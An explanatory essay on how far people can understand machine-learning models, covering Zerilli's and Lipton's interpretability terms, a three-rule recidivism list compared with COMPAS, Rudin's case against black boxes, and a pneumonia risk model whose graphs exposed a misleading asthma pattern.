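# Fathomable and Intelligible AI Systems: Can One Understand a System's Functions in Full?

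## What "fathomable" and "intelligible" mean

An AI system is fathomable if a person can take in the whole system at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind one of its outputs. It is intelligible if a person can inspect and understand each of its parts, even if nobody could hold them all in mind at once. The pairing comes from the philosopher John Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), which adds a third term, tractable, for a system whose every operation a computer can carry out and print, even if nobody can say what the operations are for. A formula with two numbers is fathomable, a list of several hundred rules is only intelligible, and a large neural network, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, is on Zerilli's account only tractable.

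Courts consult such systems about bail and parole, lenders about creditworthiness, and doctors about diagnoses. Someone refused parole or a loan may want to know why, and an inspector may want to know whether the system treats people lawfully. How well these questions can be answered depends partly on the kind of system.

### What a trained model consists of

Most AI programs once followed if-then rules that programmers had written. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, and a training procedure searches for a formula that fits them. In supervised learning, the type that matters most for decisions about people, each example pairs known facts, called input variables, with the correct answer. For instance, an example might pair the details of an old loan with whether the borrower repaid it. The formula that the training procedure finds is the trained model, and the numbers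 it sets in that formula are the model's parameters.

The simplest such formula is a linear model with one input variable, y = a + bx. Suppose x is the floor area of a flat in square metres, y is the monthly rent, and training has produced a = 200 and b = 12. The model then predicts a rent of 200 + 12 × 50 = 800 for a flat of 50 square metres, and each additional square metre adds 12, whatever the flat's size. With n input variables, the model becomes y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ. Each variable has its own weight, and a change in one variable has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Researchers call the number of input variables the model's dimensionality.

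A decision tree is a flowchart. The reader starts at the top with a question about the case (has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?) and follows the branch for each answer until reaching an end point, or leaf, that holds the prediction. Training determines the questions. A rule list is simpler, because the first rule that fits the case gives the answer. Combining many trees produces an ensemble. A random forest averages its trees' predictions or takes a majority vote among them, while in a set of boosted trees each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

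A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With weights of 1 and −1, a unit using this function computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). Raising x₁ by one raises the output by one if x₁ is already larger than x₂, but does nothing if x₁ is far below x₂, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. A single unit is easy to follow, but when each layer's outputs feed the next through millions of weights, the effect of any one input can depend on nearly all the others.

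### Three grades of access

Zerilli grades systems by how fully a person can inspect them, and each grade includes the one below it. Tractability is the lowest grade, and every technical system has it, since even a network with many millions of parameters is a finite set of operations that a machine can execute one after another. A system is intelligible if a person can also inspect its parts, and fathomable if a person can inspect the whole system at once.

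His table has a row for each level of complexity. Simple systems, such as linear regression of the kind that produced the rent formula, are tractable, intelligible and fathomable. Systems of intermediate complexity are tractable and intelligible but not fathomable. They include extensions of regression, long rule lists, boosted decision trees and random forests. Complex systems are only tractable. His examples are convolutional networks (neural networks used mostly on images), support vector machines (which separate two groups of cases by drawing a boundary in a space of many dimensions) and human beings. Including human beings is hard to reconcile with his definition of tractability, since nobody can print out the operations of a brain, but it illustrates that people routinely accept decisions from systems whose workings they cannot see.

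A model's classification depends on whether it is linear and how many input variables it has. A linear model with few variables is fathomable. With several hundred variables it no longer is, because a reader's limited memory and attention will make them lose track of the sum, even though each term is as plain as before. In a deep network (one with many layers), the terms are no longer separate, so Zerilli regards its opacity as different in kind. He calls it an opacity "in principle", but his reason is that disentangling the interactions is practically impossible. That is a weaker claim, and it allows for the possibility that better tools could change the classification. The criterion also fits his middle row poorly, since trees and forests are not linear.

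### Where the words came from

"Intelligible" had a technical use in machine learning before Zerilli wrote. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) studied generalised additive models, which replace each straight-line term of a linear model with a curve of any shape: y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The curves make the model more accurate than a linear one. Because no term mixes two variables, a user can understand each variable's contribution separately.

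Four years later, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once and, given the inputs and parameters, step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton identified decomposability with what Lou and colleagues called intelligibility. A third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

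Zerilli's "fathomability" means the same as Lipton's "simulatability". He quotes Lipton's definition and explains in a footnote that "simulatable" is apt but that he prefers the "epistemic connotations" of "fathomable". His "intelligibility" corresponds less exactly to Lipton's "decomposability". Lipton requires each input to make sense on its own, which rules out models whose variables are anonymous or are heavily processed combinations of other variables. Zerilli requires only that the model be linear, so a linear model with 300 unlabelled variables would pass his test but fail Lipton's.

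The two also differ over whether a model's type determines its grade. Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a long rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. He added that linear models often need heavily engineered input variables to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on nearly raw data. Those variables are harder to interpret, which offsets some of the benefit of the linear model's simpler formula. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, likewise counted a single-unit neural network as simulatable but excluded rule systems with too many rules.

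The terms "fathomable" and "intelligible" are rarely paired outside Zerilli's work. Researchers mostly use Lipton's terms or use "intelligible" for anything people can understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do both in their survey, first treating intelligibility as a synonym for understandability in general and later accepting it as another name for decomposability. *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) uses the word to cover explainable, interpretable and understandable alike. As a result, papers can classify the same system differently. Zerilli's table classifies random forests as intelligible, while *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says that random forests, boosted trees and neural networks usually are not. Both statements can be true, because Zerilli means that someone could inspect the forest piece by piece,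 which a doctor with a patient waiting would not do.

### Listing the operations and knowing what they are for

The lowest grade, tractability, has no counterpart among Lipton's terms. Zerilli took it from Leslie (2019), *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for public-sector teams that distinguishes two kinds of technical explanation. A formal explanation sets out the rules and calculations that turn the inputs into the output. Every model, however large, has one and is in this respect a "mathematical glass box". A semantic explanation gives the purpose of those rules and calculations, that is, the role each plays in determining the result.

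A unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) is easy to explain formally, even to a reader who doesn't know what its inputs represent. The formal explanation is an instruction anybody can follow: subtract the second number from the first, and write zero if the result is negative. A reader who learns that x₁ is the number of hours someone worked in a week and x₂ is the number in their contract can also explain the unit semantically, as computing overtime. Units in a large network don't come with such labels. Beyond the first layer, their inputs are the outputs of other units, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors without recording what any weight is for.

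The simplest models take almost no extra work to explain semantically. Leslie gives three reasons why a regression on one variable is completely interpretable: the output changes at a constant rate, it always moves in a consistent direction, and there are few enough variables for a reader to see what each part does. The second reason matters in practice because if a hiring model uses only an exam score and its output never falls as the score rises, no candidate can lose out to someone who scored lower. An applicant can check this without knowing any statistics. Zerilli sorts models by linearity and dimensionality, which is close to a shorter version of Leslie's list.

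Zerilli also connects merely tractable systems with an older distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. For Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, solving a problem properly meant first stating what has to be computed and why, and only then finding a procedure that computes it. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has one mathematical theory but can be carried out by several quite different procedures. Marr called the theory of such a problem a Type 1 theory. Other problems may be solvable only by a large number of processes acting together, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and their theory is of Type 2. He suggested protein folding as a likely case. Only a few of the forces on the chain matter at any moment, but those few keep changing, so a simplified theory has to leave out some that will turn out to be decisive.

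Zerilli likens a Type 2 theory to a formal explanation and calls networks "Type 2 systems". The comparison helps, but Marr was classifying theories of problems, whereas Zerilli classifies machines. A network trained to add numbers might do so in a way nobody could follow, even though addition has an entirely clean theory. Marr also warned that failure to find a Type 1 theory does not prove there is none, and that a big, clumsy program can hide the decisions that would have led to one. He regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum. Zerilli credits him with the view that we must give up hope of fully understanding the most complex phenomena, but Marr was less pessimistic in the 1977 paper. He wrote that the messier problems in vision involve many kinds of knowledge and that "one just has to sort them out one by one." On that view, "merely tractable" may describe how far research on a system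 has got, and could stop applying as research advances.

### Understood by whom, and in how much time

Lipton conceded that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thought that, given the limits of human thought, people could disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. His view holds for the largest systems, which take too long by any reasonable standard. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need more than three years for a network with a hundred million parameters, even if each parameter were used only once. Whether a mid-sized system is fathomable depends on who is asking and how many cases they have to check. A linear model with 200 variables, for example, takes a few minutes with a calculator.

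The proof of the four-colour theorem is a good model for a system that is tractable without being fathomable. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. They reduced the question to well over a thousand special configurations and had a computer check them. Each step is elementary, and a patient reader could verify any one of them, but nobody could work through them all by hand. Philosophers call such a proof unsurveyable because no one can take it in as a whole and see why the theorem holds.

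In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters for what they want to learn. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another, or become clear to the same person later. Zerilli's table does not specify who is trying to understand the system, although his text mentions a trained expert. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability, and they point out that people without training may need a chart or some other aid to follow even a linear regression.

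Zhou and Danks also ask what each audience wants the understanding for. Engineers who must repair or improve a system need to know its internal processes. Its users need to know what it does and under what conditions it works well. A person affected by a decision mostly needs to know which changes in the inputs would have changed the result, and anyone able to submit test cases can find that out, even for a deep network. If Zhou and Danks are right, only engineers have a direct use for a fathomable system. Zerilli would not object, since he argues that an explanation much less detailed than the full calculation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified.

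### The whole model or one case

The definition of simulatability that Zerilli borrowed contains two tests. One is whether a person can contemplate the entire model at once, and the other is whether a person can step through every calculation required for a prediction. The tests are nearly equivalent for a linear model, because every weight enters every prediction, but they can give different results for a decision tree. A tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. At a depth of twenty, the tree can contain more than a million questions, and each prediction still uses only twenty.

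Lipton saw this and proposed two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's size and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. Zerilli quotes both halves of the definition without choosing between them. The choice matters because people ask different questions about a model. An applicant refused a licence can follow the twenty answers that led to the refusal and dispute any of them. An inspector who wants to know whether any branch of the tree treats older applicants worse has to search all million branches. The tree is fathomable for the applicant's purpose and at best intelligible for the inspector's.

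### The calculation and its function

A person can know what function a system computes without knowing how the system computes it. Zhou and Danks give the example of x² − y². Someone may know that a system's output always equals this without knowing whether the system squares both numbers and subtracts, multiplies their sum by their difference, or uses one of infinitely many other methods. With 7 and 5, the first method gives 49 − 25 and the second gives 12 × 2, both of which equal 24. A person can also follow a calculation without grasping its function. Someone who followed the second method line by line could do all the arithmetic correctly and never notice that the result equals the difference of the two numbers' squares.

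Readers can misinterpret the weights in even a linear model. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts a person's flu risk from several facts, including whether they were vaccinated. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine. The arithmetic is simple either way, but a reader could follow every step and still wrongly conclude from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu.

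This casts doubt on the idea that the grades nest. Zerilli treats every fathomable system as intelligible in his table, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state that a simulatable model is also decomposable. But anyone can compute by hand the output of a linear model whose three input variables are named only V1, V2 and V3. The model passes the test of stepping through the calculation, yet nobody without the key to the variables can say what any part of it is for. Either fathoming a system requires more than carrying out its arithmetic, or some systems are fathomable without being intelligible in Lipton's sense.

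## A three-rule list that predicts re-arrest

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents a rule list that people can read without a key to its terms. The list uses a defendant's age, sex and number of prior offences to predict whether the defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years.

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
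2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.

If none of the rules fits, the prediction is no.

Daniel and Maria are two invented defendants. Daniel is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule fits him, so the list predicts re-arrest without using the other two. Maria is 24 and has three prior offences, and none of the rules fits her. The first applies only to men, the second stops at age 23, and the third requires more than three prior offences. The list therefore predicts that she won't be re-arrested, though many people would have guessed the opposite for both defendants.

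The rules distinguish three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences, which makes 18 combinations. Sex matters only below the age of 21, so twelve cells are enough to cover every adult defendant:

| Defendant | 0 or 1 prior offences | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 18–20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman aged 18–20 | no | no | yes |
| Anyone aged 21–23 | no | yes | yes |
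| Anyone aged 24 or over | no | no | yes |

The table shows a pattern that is easy to miss in the rules. For a woman with three prior offences, the list predicts re-arrest if she is 21, but not if she is 20 or 24. It is hard to see why her risk would rise when she turns 21 and fall when she turns 24. The pattern is probably a by-product of fitting thousands of people into three rules.

### How the algorithm found the rules

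An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned the list from records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing data, and 46% of the people in them faced a new charge within two years.

CORELS started with about 122 candidate conditions, each combining at most two facts, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These conditions allow about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. The algorithm gives each list a penalty equal to its error rate on the training data plus 0.005 for every rule, so an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. To avoid trying every list, CORELS calculates the lowest penalty that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If the best complete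 list found so far has a lower penalty than that, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found provably has the lowest penalty of any list built from these conditions.

That proof covers only lists made from the same conditions, with the same penalty per rule and the same training data. Angelino and colleagues repeated the search ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest. Seven runs produced essentially the three-rule list, but with the second rule stopping at age 22 rather than 23, the limit in the paper's opening example. The other three runs added a fourth rule, which predicts yes for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. That rule would change Maria's prediction from no to yes. So a person can understand a model completely even though slightly different data would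 have produced a different one.

### The commercial score it matched

The defendants in these records already had a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Equivant sells to American courts. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk-assessment tools, COMPAS uses 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents have ever been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

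The COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed CORELS, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests outsiders could understand the formula if Equivant published it. Equivant's staff may therefore understand COMPAS even though the defendants it scores cannot inspect it.

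Angelino and colleagues counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of re-arrest, and found that COMPAS was right for 66.0% of people on average across the ten tests, and CORELS for 66.5%. Each test set held about 690 people, so the difference is three or four people per test, and both methods' results varied much more than that from one test to the next. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no re-arrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

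Angelino and colleagues also found that the defendant's sex was unnecessary. When they allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS produced a two-rule list with comparable accuracy. It predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Dressel and Farid (2018) got a similar result with logistic regression, a linear model that converts its sum into a probability. Angelino and colleagues report that this model used only age and prior convictions and was about as accurate as COMPAS.

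Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper that questions the study, reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. At least on the Florida data, the other questions in the COMPAS survey seem to add little to what age and criminal record predict.

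### What a defendant or an auditor can check

Because the three-rule list is fathomable, Daniel's and Maria's lawyers can see how it reached its predictions, which they could not do with COMPAS. Daniel's lawyer can see that Daniel's age and sex alone decided his prediction. Maria's lawyer can see that one more offence would reverse her prediction, and so knows to check that the court has counted her record correctly.

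Such checks matter because clerks make mistakes. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of surveys with 130 factors will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with 3% for a list with three input variables. Officials can still miscalculate a short public formula. Angelino and colleagues mention that this happened in serious criminal cases with the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors.

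A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The CORELS list doesn't use it either, but anyone who reads the three rules can see that.

An auditor can examine all twelve cells of the table and be sure nothing was missed. Even if all 137 COMPAS questions had yes-or-no answers, there would be more than 10⁴¹ possible combinations, so an outsider can test COMPAS only on a sample. ProPublica did this in 2016 with the scores of more than 10,000 people. *Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulation, recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be misclassified as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black defendants.

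The sample showed the disparity but not its source. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that one model can reproduce another's output while using different variables. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so a formula that uses only age and record could produce scores that seem to depend on race. While the formula is secret, nobody outside the company can determine whether it depends on race.

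Anyone can see from the CORELS list that its rules do not use race, which was not an input variable. Yet its error rates differ between Black and white defendants in much the same way as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which Black defendants are younger and have more prior offences, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. When the researchers added race as an input variable, none of the best lists used it. An auditor can therefore trace the disparity to the list's rules on age and prior offences.

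### What the rules cannot settle

A court deciding whether to detain Daniel needs to know what detention would change, and the rules don't show that. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on their lists, because the lists are not causal models and don't account for the consequences of right and wrong predictions. CORELS gives both kinds of error equal weight, although wrongly predicting re-arrest may keep a harmless person in jail, and failing to predict it may free a dangerous one.

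The data record charges, which depend on what the police notice as well as on what people do. Suppose the police patrol one district more heavily than others. Its residents will have more prior offences on record and more new charges, so the third rule will look accurate there even if the residents commit no more crimes than anyone else. Testing the list on further records won't reveal this, because the same police produced those records.

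People can also disagree about whether a court should treat every man under 21 as a likely reoffender, even those with clean records. Someone could defend the rule because it is right more often than not, or reject it because Daniel can do nothing about his age or sex. More data would not settle this disagreement. Angelino and colleagues claim that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can see the model, but they do not claim that their lists are fair.

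### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. The usual way to explain one is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group their case is in.

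She calls a model "interpretable" if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject, so the term covers more than fathomable models. One example is a model whose output can only rise as a certain input rises. The law she proposes would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well, which is narrower than her title suggests. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further. It rules out black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and expresses doubt that they ever are.

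A simple model may be less accurate, and a patient whose tumour goes undetected gains little from being able to follow the calculation. Rudin argues, however, that the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is largely a myth when the input variables are meaningful in themselves, such as age and prior offences rather than single pixels. She explains this with what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. Because any dataset is finite, many quite different models may fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

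The argument gives a reason to look for a simple, accurate model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common. They are most plausible where the outcome is hard to predict from the available facts, because no model can then be much more accurate than the others. Re-arrest is hard to predict in this way, since about a third of the predictions were wrong whichever method Angelino and colleagues used. Where a complicated pattern predicts the outcome almost perfectly, every simple model may be much less accurate than the best model.

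Angelino and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and other algorithms, such as random forests, on the Florida data. But they ran the forests with default settings and gave them age only in broad bands, which left little detail for a complex model to exploit. The tie with COMPAS is more convincing because COMPAS had access to all the answers to its own survey.

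Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. She accepts that deep networks bring large gains on images, and for these she offers a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It does about as well as an ordinary network. But the comparison happens in a layer added to the end of a deep network, and the earlier layers are no easier to follow than usual.

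Recent benchmarks partly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It included no random forests or large neural networks, so it cannot show whether black boxes would have done better, but it does show how much accuracy the simplest models lose compared with other interpretable ones. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, the best methods were a type of generalised additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Decision trees at most six questions deep did worse, and linear models came near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, the methods' scores largely overlapped, and only one method was clearly worse than the rest.

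A court that wants a yes-or-no prediction may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an additive model, whereas someone pricing houses might lose much more. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison with black boxes by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That study focused on additive models, so it supports intelligible models more directly than it supports three-rule lists.

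### Whether people can follow a simple model

Calling a model fathomable implies that a person could work through it, but few researchers have checked whether people do so correctly. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models had two to five input variables with names like "a" and "b", and the instructions broke the arithmetic into steps. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case, then gave the output for a slightly altered case without redoing the whole calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

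| Model | First case correct | Altered case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Logistic regression is a standard example of a simple model, but more than a third of participants got the first case wrong. On the altered case, the results for the neural network were statistically no better than guessing.

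Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each prediction. In one of their trees, a path five questions deep took 17 operations and a path ten deep took 32. Participants took longer when there were more operations, whatever the type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on them. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so the failures may be due to the number of operations or to something about networks. Slack and colleagues also summarise six studies of rule-based models by Lage and colleagues, which found that more complex rules slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. The CORELS list needs a few comparisons and no arithmetic, so it should be easier than almost anything in these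 experiments, although neither group tested it.

Being able to follow a model is useful partly because it might help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, they randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight input variables and either visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. The two-variable model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

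Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed best, as the researchers had expected. But those who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those that saw no weights. An eight-variable linear model is fathomable by Zerilli's criterion, yet showing its weights seems to have made its predictions harder to guess. Participants also followed the two-variable model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-variable model with hidden weights, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

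The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave bathrooms a large weight, so it priced the apartment at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among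 those who got the warning.

The participants were members of the public judging apartments for a small fee, and a defence lawyer or a trained auditor might do better. The participants also looked at one case at a time, whereas the researchers studied the model as a whole and easily found its weakness. They saw the weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms, and designed the test around that.

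## A pneumonia model read one graph at a time

Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would die of pneumonia. It consists of 56 graphs, which are too many to keep in mind at once, but a doctor can read them one at a time. Doctors and researchers have found flaws in the model this way, much as researchers found the apartment model's weakness by looking at one weight, but the flaws in the pneumonia model were more dangerous.

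### Why the project held back its neural networks

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project about the cost of health care compared several ways of predicting whether a pneumonia patient would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

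The reason was that another method in the comparison, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent asthmatics home. Lipton points out that the prediction would then have stopped being true, because it depended on the aggressive treatment.

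The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell which other patterns needed removing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have learned to rate them as low-risk without anyone noticing. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a negative weight that anyone could see and change.

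### The additive model and its accuracy

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and has 46 input variables, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-rays. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Their main model was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It has a curve for each input variable, like the additive models of Lou and colleagues, and extra terms for some pairs of variables:

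ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability that the patient dies. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of death, which Caruana and colleagues call the risk score. On the right, β₀ is the same baseline for every patient, and Σ means "add up". The patient's value for input variable j is xⱼ, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of that variable's curve at that value. The term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) depends on two variables together, and a heat map can show it with a colour for each combination of values.

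The training procedure fits the single-variable curves first, then searches for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which together with the 46 curves makes 56 graphs. Each curve is the sum of many small decision trees, but those trees all use the same variable, so a reader can look at the curve and ignore the trees.

GA2M had an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.854 for the additive model without pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The test set probably contains fewer than 500 deaths, so the order of the closest methods may be due to chance. Caruana and colleagues didn't retrain the neural networks, but they put the networks' AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression on this dataset, roughly level with GA2M. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning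 for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, also describes the neural networks and GA2M as equally accurate.

Much of GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the curves. For the regression, medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges, such as ages 69 to 72. When the researchers gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

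### One patient's risk

Ruth is an invented 86-year-old patient with asthma. The baseline and age contribution below follow figures in the paper, and the other contributions are made up for illustration.

| Part of the model | Contribution to Ruth's score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| High blood urea nitrogen (a possible sign of kidney damage) | +0.45 |
| 40 breaths a minute | +0.40 |
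| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| The other 51 graphs, added up | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **−1.20** |

The model converts the score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^1.20). Ruth's predicted risk of dying is about 23%, roughly twice the average.

### Repairing the asthma graph

Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, so its graph has only two levels, and the level for asthmatics shows the lower risk. A doctor can see at once that it would be dangerous to use this pattern to decide whom to admit. Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because hospitals had treated the asthmatics in the test set just as aggressively, so the pattern made the predictions more accurate.

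Whether the graph needs repair depends on what the model is used for. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2017), describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, presumably because they want to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care. A hospital, however, wants to know what would happen without that care.

The hospital can set the asthma term to zero, which raises Ruth's score to −0.90 and her risk to 29%. It can also redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk, and a contribution of +0.30 would bring hers to 35%. Neither repair requires retraining or changes any other graph. Caruana and colleagues centre every graph so that its average contribution across the training patients is zero. Deleting a graph therefore leaves those patients' average score unchanged.

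Nobody can tell from the records how high the redrawn level should be, because few asthmatics went without intensive treatment and it would be unethical to withhold it to find out. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests another remedy. The researchers could add an input variable for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, then retrain the model. The new variable would probably absorb the effect of the extra care, and the asthma graph would show a raised risk. But this works only if someone recorded the specialist's visits.

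Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because there would be no asthma graph to reveal the problem and correcting it would be harder. The model could still learn the pattern from other variables that tend to accompany asthma.

The graphs also revealed problems that nobody in the 1990s project had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers had been right to worry about what else the neural networks might have learned. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no patients in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

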